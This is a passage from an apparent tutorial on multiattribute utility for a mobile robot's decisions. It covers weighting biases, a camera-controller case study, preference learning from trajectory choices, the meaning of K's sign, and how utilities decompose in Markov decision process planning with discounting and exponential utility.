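Splitting bias can also distort weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes in total. The objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several weighting methods but was smaller with those that inferred weights from judgments of whole options.

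One explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. Suppose the operator's weights in a sum should be 0.5 for damage and 0.25 each for time and energy, but the operator moves only halfway from equal weights to these values. With three attributes, the weight on damage starts at 0.33 and ends at about 0.42. If the analyst splits damage into body, wheels and sensors, there are five attributes, and the total weight on damage starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.55. Jacobi and Hobbs tested this explanation on employees of an electric utility in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. Each person weighted the attributes twice, once all together and once group by group, and the results were consistent with the explanation.

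Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) showed in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that weights averaged over large groups tend towards equality. An effect in the averages therefore does not prove that individuals are biased, which is why it matters to test the same person twice.

The effect also occurs outside student samples and invented problems. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, studied the regulation of a real lake and river system with local residents and university students, and tried to reduce the bias through instruction and training. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, report that the bias has appeared even when participants had instructions to avoid it. Their own analysis of 61 environmental and energy decisions suggests that the structure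 of the list can substantially affect the weights. But they found no general tendency towards equal weights, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation. Analysts may also describe an objective in more detail because it matters more, so real cases alone can't establish the cause.

The robot's analyst can check for splitting by asking the operator about the whole group. If damage consists of body damage and sensor damage, with constants kₐ and k_b, the formula gives a utility of kₐ + k_b + Kkₐk_b to a run with both at their best and everything else at its worst. The operator can judge the same run directly by answering a probability question. If the formula's utility is much higher than the operator's, splitting has probably inflated the constants.

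### Choosing a controller for a robot with a camera

In *Multi-Attribute Utility Analysis in the Choice of Vision-Based Robot Controllers*, Gans and Hutchinson (2008) applied the whole procedure to robots that steer by camera. Image-based control moves the target smoothly across the camera image, but the robot may make large and possibly damaging movements. Position-based control moves the robot along a short path, but the target may leave the camera's view. A switched controller picks one of these methods at random at each step.

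The decision maker for the first task was a graduate student with two years' experience in the field. There were three attributes:

- the largest deviation from a straight path in the image, from 0 to 175 pixels
- the largest deviation from a straight path in space, from 0 to 1.5 metres
- the failure rate, from 0 to 20 per cent.

The student's answers about sure equivalents and probabilities gave nearly straight curves. Gans and Hutchinson then simulated five controllers from 30,000 starting positions. The switched controller that used image-based control a quarter of the time had the highest expected utility, 0.617, just ahead of position-based control at 0.613. It also failed least often, in 9 per cent of runs, compared with 14 per cent for position-based and 20 per cent for image-based control.

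The published constants are inconsistent. Those for the image (0.35), space (0.375) and failure (0.15) add up to 0.875, so K should be about +0.50. The paper gives −0.8187, which would give a perfect controller a utility of only 0.69. The text also describes failure as the most heavily weighted attribute, although its constant is the smallest. A failure constant of about 0.77 would fit both the text and the published K, so 0.15 may be a misprint. The paper's sensitivity analysis supports this, because position-based control scores higher than the winning controller when the failure constant is between 0.15 and 0.34.

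Two other choices weaken the result. The failure rate is a probability, not an outcome of a single run, so the objection to the probability of a collision applies to it too. Gans and Hutchinson also paired the best fifth of each controller's image results with the best fifth of its spatial results, and so on down to the worst. But a run with a small deviation in the image may have a large one in space, and the multiplicative form depends on which levels actually occur together.

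The second task was to dock an unmanned aircraft with a fuel line trailing behind a tanker plane. The decision maker was a research director with more than 35 years' experience in aerospace engineering. The attributes were the final position error (with a constant of 0.65), the distance still to go when the tanker left the camera's view (0.8), and the docking time (0.3). These constants give K = −0.925. The director considered losing sight of the tanker dangerous, whereas an aircraft that failed to dock could try again.

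Gans and Hutchinson compared both controllers with lenses of 6, 12 and 25 millimetres, using 30,000 simulated runs for each combination. Position-based control with the wide-angle 6-millimetre lens scored highest, at 0.912, followed by image-based control with the same lens, at 0.906. Varying the constants for position error and time did not change which combination scored highest. Lowering the constant for losing sight of the tanker below 0.7 favoured the 12-millimetre lens, and lowering it below 0.325 favoured the 25-millimetre lens.

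The study therefore supports the choice of lens more strongly than the choice of controller. The fitted curve for losing sight of the tanker rises by up to 0.08 in places where it should fall, much more than the 0.006 difference between the two leading options. An analyst should check that a fitted curve never reverses the operator's preferences, even if it passes close to all of the operator's answers.

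### Learning weights from choices between trajectories

An operator may find it easier to choose between two runs than to answer questions about probabilities. A program can show the operator pairs of trajectories, each a complete path with its timing, and infer the weights from the operator's choices.

Suppose for simplicity that utility is a sum and the curves are straight lines. The operator chooses between two trajectories. One causes 1,000 euros less damage, which is a tenth of the damage scale, and the other is 15 minutes faster, which is a quarter of the time scale. If the operator chooses less damage, 0.1k₁ is greater than 0.25k₂, so k₂ is less than 0.4k₁. If the operator would accept the extra 1,000 euros of damage to save 30 minutes, k₂ is more than 0.2k₁. A third choice, between 1,000 euros and 20 minutes, would show whether k₂ is above or below 0.3k₁.

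People do not always choose consistently, so programs often assume that the operator chooses trajectory A over trajectory B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B))).

Here β measures how consistently the operator chooses. If β is 0, the operator chooses at random, and if it is large, the operator almost always chooses the trajectory with the higher utility. The program searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight, so the choices determine only the ratios between the weights unless the analyst fixes the scale.

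The program can save the operator's time by asking only questions that might affect the decision. Ha and Haddawy developed this idea for direct trade-off questions, assuming that utility is a sum. Their planner first removes every plan that is worse than another on all attributes. It then asks the trade-off question likely to eliminate the most plans, and repeats this until the user is satisfied with the plans that remain. Ha and Haddawy tested the planner on the treatment of deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot.

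Some weights can't be recovered from choices, however many the operator makes. If every slower trajectory also uses proportionally more energy, the analyst can estimate only the combined weight of time and energy. Including slow runs that save energy fixes this. A missing attribute is harder to detect. An operator who avoids the yard because the robot's noise annoys the drivers' dispatcher will seem to care more about damage than they do. Mistaken beliefs can have a similar effect, since an operator who rejects a path close to a vehicle may strongly dislike damage or may overestimate the chance of a collision.

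The set of options can also change the weights. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* describes a laboratory experiment in which price increases that widened the range of prices led people to buy more. The average participant would pay about 17 per cent more after the experimenter added a seemingly irrelevant option. These were choices between products, but an operator who has just seen a 70-minute trajectory may also mind a 10-minute delay less. The analyst should therefore repeat some comparisons with different alternatives present.

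Choices between trajectories with known results also can't determine K. For the new operator, whose K is positive, the sum

ln(1 + Kk₁u₁) + ln(1 + Kk₂u₂) + ln(1 + Kk₃u₃)

equals ln(1 + Ku), which rises whenever u rises. The sum therefore ranks sure runs exactly as the operator does, and a program that used it as the utility function would predict all those choices correctly. But it would treat the two coin tosses from the additive independence test as equally good. With energy at 500 watt-hours, the operator's expected utility is 0.41 for the toss that pairs good damage with good time and 0.35 for the toss that mixes good with bad. To learn K, the program has to include choices between gambles, such as a path with a 10 per cent chance of collision and a slower path with none, and state the probabilities so that the operator does not have to guess them.

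## Reading the trade-offs off the formula

Constants such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are hard to judge by eye. An analyst can translate them into trade-offs, such as how much risk of a wreck the robot would accept to arrive an hour sooner, and ask the operator whether those trade-offs look right.

### Weights as accident probabilities

Suppose an operator's utility function is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.6 for damage, 0.3 for time and 0.1 for energy. The robot can make a safe run in 70 minutes, or take a shortcut that lasts 10 minutes but has a probability p of causing the worst damage, 10,000 euros. Both use the same energy. The shortcut gains 0.3 in utility for certain and loses 0.6 with probability p, so the robot takes it whenever 0.6p is less than 0.3. With these weights, the robot will therefore accept any risk of 10,000 euros in damage below 50% to save an hour.

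The same division works for other gains. The full energy saving justifies adding up to 0.1/0.6, or 17 percentage points, to the chance of a wreck. If the time curve is a straight line, saving 6 minutes justifies adding up to 5 points. Only the difference in probability matters in a sum, so if the slow run already had a 5 per cent chance of a wreck, the shortcut could have up to 55 per cent.

An operator who finds a 50 per cent risk absurd has to change the weights, however reasonable they looked. If the operator would accept at most a 1 per cent chance of wrecking the robot to save the full hour, the weight on time must be one hundredth of the weight on damage. With energy still at a third of time's weight, the new weights are about 0.987 for damage, 0.010 for time and 0.003 for energy. Someone rating "importance" is unlikely to say that damage matters a hundred times as much as time, but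 a 1 per cent limit implies that ratio over these ranges. The limit still doesn't cap total risk, because a robot that took such a shortcut every day would wreck itself about once in 100 days.

Prices provide a second check. If the damage curve is also a straight line, the hour is worth 5,000 euros of damage under the original weights and 100 euros under the revised ones. The original weights imply a price of more than 4,000 euros per kilowatt-hour, and the revised ones about 83 euros, while electricity costs 0.30 euros. A research station that has promised to cut its energy use may pay a premium, but the operator should see the figure before agreeing to it.

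### A robot near a staircase

Poole (1996), in *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, describes a robot that has to get into a laboratory in an office building. Some direct routes pass a staircase, and the robot has a 10 per cent chance of falling each time it passes. Utility is a prize plus whatever remains of 200 units of resources. The prize is 1,000 if the robot reaches the laboratory, −1,000 if it crashes and 0 if neither happens.

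Dividing the gain by the possible loss still gives the acceptable risk, even though these numbers do not run from 0 to 1. A robot that would otherwise be sure to arrive loses 2,000 units of prize if it crashes. The table leaves out the few units that a crashed robot saves by not finishing its trip.

| Journey between room 101 and | Direct route | Long route | Saving | Highest acceptable chance of a fall |
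|---|---|---|---|---|
| the laboratory door | 50 | 70 | 20 | 1% |
| room 123 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 2% |
| room 111 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 4.5% |

With a 10 per cent chance of a fall, the robot should take the long way every time. Even saving the whole budget of 200 units would only just justify one trip past the stairs. The sample plan in the paper nevertheless begins with the 10-unit route past them. Poole intends the plan to show how the calculation works, not as a realistic example.

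With the same numbers, the robot accepts much more risk when its alternative is to stay put. A successful trip in the sample plan has a utility of 1,090, a fall at the start has −810, and doing nothing leaves the 200 units, for a utility of 200. The robot should therefore set out if the chance of a fall is below (1,090 − 200)/(1,090 + 810), or 47 per cent. A designer who chose −1,000 because a crash seemed about as bad as an arrival seemed good might not have intended such a high limit. Lowering it to 1 per cent would require a crash value of about −88,000.

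### What the sign of K means

In the multiplicative form, the ratio of two constants no longer gives the acceptable risk. Moving time from its worst to its best level raises utility by

k₂(1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₃u₃),

so the gain depends on damage and energy too. Take the operator whose constants were 0.5 for damage, 0.2 for time and 0.1 for energy, which gave K = 1.10, and keep energy at its worst level. The full time gain is worth 0.2 when damage is at its worst. When there is no damage, it is worth 0.2 × (1 + 1.10 × 0.5), or about 0.31. For the operator with constants of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, K was −0.29, and the same gain is worth 0.3 with the worst damage and about 0.25 with none.

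| | K = 1.10 | K = 0 | K = −0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants (damage, time, energy) | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Full time gain, worst damage | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Full time gain, no damage | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Highest acceptable chance of the worst damage for the full time gain | 51% | 50% | 45% |

The last row compares the time gain on an undamaged run with the loss from a wreck on a fast run. That loss is k₁(1 + Kk₂). Dividing k₂ by k₁ would give 40 per cent for the first operator and 50 per cent for the last. The energy level doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies the gain and the loss by the same factor.

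A positive K means good levels of different attributes reinforce one another. For example, an early return might be useful mainly because the robot can start its next run, which a wrecked robot can't do. A negative K means good levels partly substitute for one another. For instance, the station might cope with either a repair or a lost hour but struggle with both on the same day, so speed matters more once the robot is damaged.

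Neither attitude is a mistake. Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2006) discuss the same question for health and wealth in *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking*, without judging which attitude is right. One person may value money less when too ill to enjoy it, while another may value it more because it can make an illness easier to live with.

### Hazards that strike together

The sign of K matters most when one event can harm several attributes. Suppose the robot can work at one of two sites. At the first, a storm hits one run in ten, causing 10,000 euros of damage and lengthening the run to 70 minutes. At the second, one run in ten has the same damage and a different one in ten has the same delay. All other runs cause no damage and take 10 minutes, and every run uses 500 watt-hours. Damage is equally likely at both sites, and so is delay, so an operator with K = 0 is indifferent between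 them.

The stormy site's expected utility minus the second site's is 0.1 × Kk₁k₂. With K = 1.10, the stormy site scores 0.729 and the second site 0.718, so the operator prefers the stormy site. A delay reduces this operator's utility little on a run that damage has already spoiled, and more runs have neither problem. With K = −0.29, the stormy site scores 0.764 and the second site 0.769, so the operator prefers the second site, where the hazards occur separately. That operator would prefer the second site until each hazard affected about 10.6 per cent of its runs.

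Scott Richard named this preference for separate harms in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* (1975). A decision maker is multivariate risk averse if they would rather have some attributes at good levels and others at bad ones than gamble on all good or all bad. Richard derived three separable forms and showed that only the "negative multiplicative form", in which K is below 0, has this property. *A Note on Multivariate Risk and Separable Utility Functions* later extended his results on multivariate risk to much less regular utility functions. Eeckhoudt and colleagues call the preference "correlation aversion" and trace the idea to a 1952 work by the statistician Bruno de Finetti.

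Their proof amounts to moving terms across an inequality. Suppose damage costs at least as much utility on a late run as on a punctual one:

u(no damage, late) − u(damage, late) ≥ u(no damage, punctual) − u(damage, punctual).

Collecting the two mixed runs on one side and halving everything gives

½u(no damage, late) + ½u(damage, punctual) ≥ ½u(no damage, punctual) + ½u(damage, late),

which says that an even chance of one harm or the other is at least as good as an even chance of neither or both.

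A storm may also make damage less predictable without making it worse on average. This uncertainty lowers the expected utility of an operator who is risk-averse on damage, and the loss is proportional to 1 + Kk₂u₂. If K is negative, the loss is smaller on a quick run, so the operator would rather face the uncertainty on a quick run, an attitude Eeckhoudt and colleagues call "cross prudence". If K is positive, the operator would rather face it on a slow run.

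Aversion to risk on each attribute does not determine K. The operator with K = 1.10 is risk-averse on both damage and time, yet prefers the stormy site. In *Multivariate risk attitude*, Beccacece (2024) uses an example about a plant disease to distinguish rejecting every fair bet from being multivariate risk averse. The first policy always leaves half the plants dead, and the survivors are either all healthy or all sick, with equal probability. The second has an even chance of killing every plant or keeping them all alive, half of them healthy and half sick. Under both policies, on average, a quarter of the plants are healthy, a quarter are sick and half are dead. A decision maker who rejects every fair bet but is not multivariate risk averse chooses the second policy, despite the risk of losing everything. One who is multivariate risk averse but does not reject every fair bet chooses the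 first and, under the example's formula, even prefers it to a guaranteed result with the same averages.

Evidence about people's preferences is mixed. According to Eeckhoudt and colleagues, Viscusi and Evans found in data on workplace injuries that money was worth more to people in good health, which corresponds to a positive K. For minor injuries alone, they almost always found the opposite. If an operator's attitude changes with the severity of the harm in this way, the multiplicative form can't represent it, because K has the same sign at every level. Eeckhoudt and colleagues give a utility function that allows such a change, xy − ½x²y², where x and y lie between 0 and 1. It is correlation averse only where xy is above one half.

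Errors in the constants can also give K the wrong sign. Raising each of the constants 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 by 0.07 brings their total to 1.01 and makes K slightly negative. It is therefore worth checking the sign by asking the operator directly about the two sites, and reassessing the constants if the answer conflicts with K.

### The same ranking with different attitudes to risk

The value of a faster run depends on damage whenever K is not 0, but mutual utility independence requires trade-offs between time and energy not to depend on damage. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and shows how both can be true. For a positive K, the previous section used this sum, ln(1 + Ku), to rank sure runs. If K is negative, ln(1 + Ku) falls as utility rises, so it would rank runs backwards. Dividing by K corrects this and covers both cases:

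V = [ln(1 + Kk₁u₁) + ln(1 + Kk₂u₂) + ln(1 + Kk₃u₃)] / K.

V always rises with u, so it ranks sure outcomes exactly as u does. V is also a sum with one term for each attribute, and it approaches the ordinary weighted sum as K approaches 0.

When two runs have the same damage, their damage terms are equal and cancel out of the comparison. Starting from a 45-minute run that uses 300 watt-hours, the operator with K = 1.10 would accept about 7 extra minutes to save 100 watt-hours, whether the robot is undamaged or wrecked. Time and energy each count about 1.55 times as much with no damage as with the worst damage, so the exchange rate between them does not change.

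The formula for V can be turned round to give

u = (e^(KV) − 1)/K.

This curve bends upwards if K is positive, which makes the operator risk seeking over V, and downwards if K is negative, which makes the operator risk averse. *Decomposing the Cross Derivatives of a Multiattribute Utility Function* proves more generally that a decision maker with an additive value function is multivariate risk averse if and only if they are risk averse over value. With other value functions, a decision maker can be risk seeking over value and still be multivariate risk averse.

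Harvey (1986), in *Utility Functions for Infinite-Period Planning*, builds utility functions for public policy in the same two steps, with the results in successive years as the attributes. A sum of yearly values sets the trade-offs between years, and a "multiperiod risk function" of that sum sets the attitude to risk. Society is indifferent to whether bad years occur together if this function is a straight line, but otherwise may want to avoid the "catastrophe" of two bad results together.

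Two operators can therefore agree about every completed run and disagree about risky choices. With suitable single-attribute curves, an operator with constants of 0.68, 0.34 and 0.19 (so K = −0.52) ranks all sure outcomes exactly like the one with constants of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. But they would choose opposite sites in the storm example, and the highest chance of a wreck they would accept for the full time gain is 40 per cent for one and 51 per cent for the other. Their constants for damage are 0.68 and 0.5 although they make the same trade-offs between sure outcomes, so a constant does not measure how much an attribute matters apart from risk.

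For wealth x and health y, the functions √(xy) and −1/(xy), both from Eeckhoudt and colleagues' families of examples, rise whenever xy rises, so they rank sure outcomes identically. But they can rank gambles differently. √(xy) gives a higher expected utility to an even chance of wealth and health both being good or both being bad, while −1/(xy) gives a higher one to a gamble that always pairs a good level of one with a bad level of the other.

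A utility function built on an additive value function need not be multiplicative. Abbas gives the example of an investor who values payments x and y, received in different years, as x + βy, where β discounts the later payment. If the investor's utility is an exponential function of that total, it can be written as a function of x times a function of y, but if it is the logarithm of the total, it cannot. According to *Multiattribute Utility Satisfying a Preference for Combining Good with Bad*, a decision maker who prefers to combine good lotteries with bad ones, and who wants more of every attribute, should use a weighted average of multiattribute exponential utilities.

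### Constant and changing exchange rates

If each attribute's curve is a straight line, a weighted sum has the same exchange rates everywhere. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, one minute is worth about 83 euros of damage or 20 watt-hours, whether the run takes 15 minutes or 65. Abbas considers constant exchange rates suitable for cash flows over several years if the discount rate is the same every year. They don't suit wealth and breathable air, because the money needed to make up for losing some air depends on how much air is left.

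The rate is constant because the terms in Abbas's formula are straight lines. Abbas attributes it to the additive value function, but a sum of curved terms has changing rates. Suppose the operator with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 has a straight line for damage and the previous section's curve for time, which is steeper for long runs. Cutting a run from 70 minutes to 60 is then worth about 1,080 euros of damage, while cutting it from 20 minutes to 10 is worth about 620.

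Harvey finds the same pattern in decisions that spread costs over time. People are typically more willing to take on a cost in a year when costs are low than in one when they are already high. Most cost-benefit studies use a straight-line value for each year, which ignores this.

An exchange rate can also be constant in percentage terms. Abbas uses the value function xy^η for consumption x and health y. A small percentage loss of health is then offset by a percentage gain in consumption η times as large, however rich or healthy the person is, so a richer person needs more money to offset the same loss. The logarithm of this function, ln x + η ln y, is a sum of curved terms and ranks outcomes the same way.

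### When one attribute can make up for another

A weighted sum lets good levels of one attribute compensate for bad levels of another. Suppose damage has a weight of 0.6, the other two attributes have weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and utility falls linearly with damage. Moving from the worst to the best levels of time and energy then offsets damage equal to two-thirds of the scale. The robot therefore prefers a 10-minute run that uses 100 watt-hours and causes 6,600 euros of damage to an undamaged run at the worst levels of time and energy.

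Replacing the sum with a multiplicative function does not prevent this, because V is also a sum. For the operator with K = 1.10, the best time and energy use make up for even more damage, about 8,100 euros. Compensation stops only when an attribute's worst level makes the whole outcome as bad as possible. Abbas calls this condition "attribute dominance" and suggests it may apply to health and consumption, or to legroom in a car below some minimum. If every attribute meets this condition and they are utility independent, utility is a pure product of single-attribute scores. The logarithm of that product is a sum, but a score of 0 contributes minus infinity, which no gain elsewhere can offset.

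Full compensation is easiest to defend when the operator can make the exchange. A repair bill qualifies if the station both pays it and benefits from the faster delivery, and if the repair leaves the robot as good as before. The scale must also exclude levels where an attribute becomes essential, as air does. The argument is much weaker for an injured bystander, who gains nothing from the hour saved, and for harm that nobody can repair. An average can count these losses as offset even though no exchange takes place.

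The analyst can test this by showing the operator the most extreme exchange the formula allows, which is accepting 6,600 euros of damage in return for the best time and energy use. If the operator rejects it but accepts smaller exchanges, the formula probably needs a larger weight on damage or a damage curve that falls faster over the first few thousand euros.

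## Using the function when outcomes build up step by step

So far the operator has scored finished runs. A moving robot, however, has to choose one step at a time. Each step adds damage, energy use and delay to totals that remain uncertain until the run ends.

Most planning programs treat such a problem as a Markov decision process. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) uses a version with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward for each move, and the number of moves before the process ends. For the robot, a state might be a location on the site, with penalties in place of rewards. The solution is a policy, a rule that specifies an action for each state and time step.

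### Why planners want costs that add up

Suppose the robot reaches a gate and can continue by ramp or by lift. The ramp always takes 10 minutes. The lift takes 4 minutes if it is free and 14 if it is busy. These are equally likely, so the lift averages 9 minutes. If the operator wants the lowest average total time, the robot should take the lift whether it has already used 5 minutes or 45, because the time already used adds equally to both totals.

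Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, describe this as the Markov property: to choose well from here on, the robot needs to know its current state but not its history. The planner can then work backwards from the end of the run. The gate is worth 9 minutes, so a 12-minute leg that leads to the gate is worth 21. In general, the lowest expected cost V from state s is

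V(s) = min over actions of Σ p(s′)[c + V(s′)],

where p(s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′ and c is the cost of that move. This is the Bellman equation. It saves a great deal of work. Ten gates in a row with two options each allow 1,024 combinations of choices, but the planner needs to make only ten comparisons.

### Which formulas split into steps

A weighted sum with straight-line curves splits into step costs. With weights of 0.6 for damage, 0.3 for time and 0.1 for energy, the utility of a run is

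u = 1.075 − 0.00006 × euros − 0.005 × minutes − 0.00025 × watt-hours.

A leg that takes 5 minutes, uses 40 watt-hours and has a 2 per cent chance of causing 1,000 euros of damage therefore lowers expected utility by 0.025 + 0.010 + 0.0012, or about 0.036. The planner adds up these losses leg by leg and never needs the total time, energy or damage. If the robot is wrecked, the planner must count the wait until a technician arrives. Otherwise an early crash would appear to save time, a fault that can also affect driving scores.

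A curved function causes no problems if it applies within a single step. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a car that hits something. The risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact, but many light impacts do not add up to one heavy one. So the planner can convert each impact into harm and then add up the harm.

A curve over the total works differently. If the operator cares only about whether the samples arrive within 50 minutes, the best choice at the gate depends on the time already used.

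| Time used at the gate | Arrival by ramp | Arrival by lift | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 40 | 34 or 44 | Either |
| 38 minutes | 48 | 42 or 52 | Ramp |
| 42 minutes | 52 | 46 or 56 | Lift |

A smooth curve can have the same effect. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, use an agent whose utility is minus the square root of its total cost. It chooses between a certain cost of 0.48 and an even chance of a cost of 0.10 or 1.00. If its total cost so far is 0.10, the gamble has the higher expected utility, at −0.748 against −0.762. If its total cost so far is 1.00, the certain cost does, at −1.217 against −1.231.

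Replacing each step's cost with its utility does not solve the problem, because the utility of a total is generally not the sum of the utilities of its parts. For example, five 12-minute legs would each pass a 50-minute test, but the whole run would take an hour and fail it.

### Keeping track of totals

The general remedy is to include the total in the state. The state "at the gate" becomes "at the gate after 38 minutes", and the Markov property holds again.

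*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn a utility function of totals into step rewards. Each step earns the utility of the total after the step minus the utility of the total before it. When the planner adds these differences, everything cancels except the utility of the final total. For example, one operator's time utilities were 0.75 at 29 minutes, 0.5 at 45 and 0.25 at 58. A 16-minute leg that starts at minute 29 lowers utility by 0.25, and so does a 13-minute leg that starts at minute 45.

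The drawback is the number of states. A site with 200 locations has 200 states if the planner tracks only location. Also tracking time in whole minutes from 0 to 70 raises the number to 14,200. Adding damage in steps of 100 euros and energy in steps of 10 watt-hours raises the number to about 73 million.

Several things can reduce this number. In a weighted sum, the planner needs to track only the attributes with curved terms, because past amounts of the others add the same constant to every option. The robot may have to track its battery charge anyway, since the charge limits where it can go. Koenig and colleagues describe planners that store a function of the running total for each location instead of a separate number for each level, often approximating it with straight-line pieces. The number of pieces typically grows as the calculation proceeds. A cruder option is to plan only a few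 steps ahead, but Koenig and Simmons warn that such a planner can miss later consequences.

With a multiplicative function, the planner generally has to track all three totals even if every curve is a straight line, because the value of saving a minute depends on how much damage the robot has taken.

### When adding utilities over time is justified

The same independence questions arise when the attributes are the results of successive periods. Suppose the station sends the robot out every day and wants to score a whole sequence of days.

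*Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) gives a simplified version of a well-known answer by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. It rests on two main conditions.

1. Trade-offs between the first two days do not depend on what happens later.
2. If two sequences start with the same day, removing that day and moving everything else forward by one day does not change which sequence is better. This is stationarity.

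Together with some technical conditions, including one that makes the very distant future matter little, these imply that the operator ranks sequences by

u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …,

where x₁ is the first day's result and the discount factor ρ is between 0 and 1. Stationarity is the condition that evidence most often contradicts, and its failures have led researchers to propose other patterns of discounting. It is also a poor fit for a single run with a deadline, since the choice between ramp and lift can change when the robot reaches the gate later.

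These conditions concern sequences with known results, so they lead to a value function. To add utilities when the results are uncertain, the operator's preferences must also satisfy additive independence across days. This requires the operator to be indifferent between two 50-50 gambles. The first gives a collision on both days or on neither, and the second gives a collision on the first day only or on the second day only. An operator with one spare robot might well prefer the second gamble, because it rules out losing two robots.

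Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, separates two parts of this requirement. The first is that preferences among gambles on the future do not depend on the past. With stationarity, continuity and a condition that rules out indifference between everything, this gives

U(x₁, x₂, …) = v(x₁) + B(x₁)U(x₂, x₃, …),

where B is between 0 and 1. The second part is that preferences among gambles on the first two periods do not depend on later ones. Adding it makes B a constant and gives the discounted sum.

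The Bellman method requires only that today's result not change which future plan is best. Epstein's formula meets this condition, although it lets today's result change the weight of the whole future. It therefore allows preferences that a sum rules out. For example, if the future has a weight of 0.8 after a good day and 0.9 after a bad one, the operator would rather have one bad day for certain, on an unknown date, than an even chance of two bad days or none.

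The robot's problem combines several attributes, uncertainty and time. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer gave a formula for this case in 1973. The formula takes a weighted sum of attribute utilities, averages it over uncertain events and discounts it by period. They noted that nobody had yet worked out a joint set of conditions that would justify it.

### What discounting does to late damage

Discounting gives later costs less weight. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates about an endless future imply a preference for having good things sooner, at least for some broad classes of sequences. Discounting also keeps an endless sum of costs finite, and Koenig and colleagues say planners often use it "purely for mathematical convenience".

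Within a single run, this convenience can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a programmer sets the discount factor at 0.99 per minute. A collision that costs 8,000 euros then counts as only about 4,380 euros if it happens an hour from now. If the robot must choose between a 3 per cent chance of that collision now and a 5 per cent chance in an hour, the discounted expected costs are 240 and 219 euros. The robot chooses the greater risk, although the station would pay the same bill for either collision. Delaying the bill by an hour would save the station about 5 cents at an interest rate of 5 per cent a year.

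Discounting also distorts the weight given to delay. With the same factor, the first ten minutes of a run count as 9.6 minutes and the ten minutes after the first hour count as only 5.2, even though the operator whose time curve appears above minds the later minutes more.

A run that is certain to end does not need a discount factor to keep its total cost finite. A factor of 0.99 per minute would be appropriate if there were a 1 per cent chance each minute that the run would be cancelled at no further cost, because later costs would then be less likely to occur. Discounting repair bills over many years also makes sense, because the station can invest the money until they are due. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a bill due in 20 years counts for 38 per cent of its amount. This argument does not apply to injuries, because health cannot be invested as money can.

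### Exponential utility as the exception

An exponential utility is curved but does not require the planner to track totals. Suppose the operator wants to minimise the expected value of exp(0.2 × minutes), a penalty that grows by about 22 per cent with every extra minute. For the ramp, the penalty is exp(2), or about 7.4. For the lift, it is the average of exp(0.8) and exp(2.8), or about 9.3. The robot should therefore take the ramp, even though the lift is a minute faster on average.

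If the robot has already used 30 minutes, both penalties are multiplied by exp(6), so the ramp is still better. The planner can use a Bellman equation in which step costs multiply instead of adding:

W(s) = min over actions of Σ p(s′)exp(0.2c)W(s′),

where W is the lowest expected penalty from a state, and W = 1 at the end of the run. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) gives the same method in logarithms, following work by Howard and Matheson in 1972. Taking the logarithm of 9.3 and dividing by 0.2 gives 11.2, so this operator considers the lift as bad as a certain 11.2 minutes.

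Koenig and Simmons explain that this works because adding 30 minutes to every outcome of a gamble adds exactly 30 minutes to the equivalent sure time. Only straight-line and exponential utility functions have this property. According to Koenig and colleagues, the step factors also behave much like discount factors, so programmers can often adapt existing planners, sometimes with only a few changes.

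But exponential utility assumes that the operator's attitude to risk never changes, so it can't represent a deadline or a person who becomes less cautious as they grow richer. The coefficient also needs checking. At 0.2 per minute, a 50-50 chance of 10 or 70 minutes is as bad as a certain 66.5 minutes. The operator in the earlier example said 45 minutes, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.0113. The ramp is better only when the coefficient is above about 0.082, so that operator would choose the lift if only time mattered.

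A high coefficient can even give every plan an infinite expected penalty. Koenig and Simmons describe a gripper that takes a minute to stack a block and succeeds one time in ten. If it keeps trying until it succeeds, the expected penalty is infinite for any coefficient above about 0.105, because the penalty grows faster with each attempt than the chance of needing another shrinks.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that discounting makes the Bellman equation change over time, so the best action in a given state may change too. For example, if discounting has reduced the weight of costs to a quarter by the time the robot reaches the gate, its coefficient of 0.2 has in effect dropped to 0.05, and the robot will take the lift. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies another approach,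 which applies the same risk adjustment afresh at every step. This version always has an optimal policy that depends only on the state, but its objective differs from the exponential utility of the discounted total.

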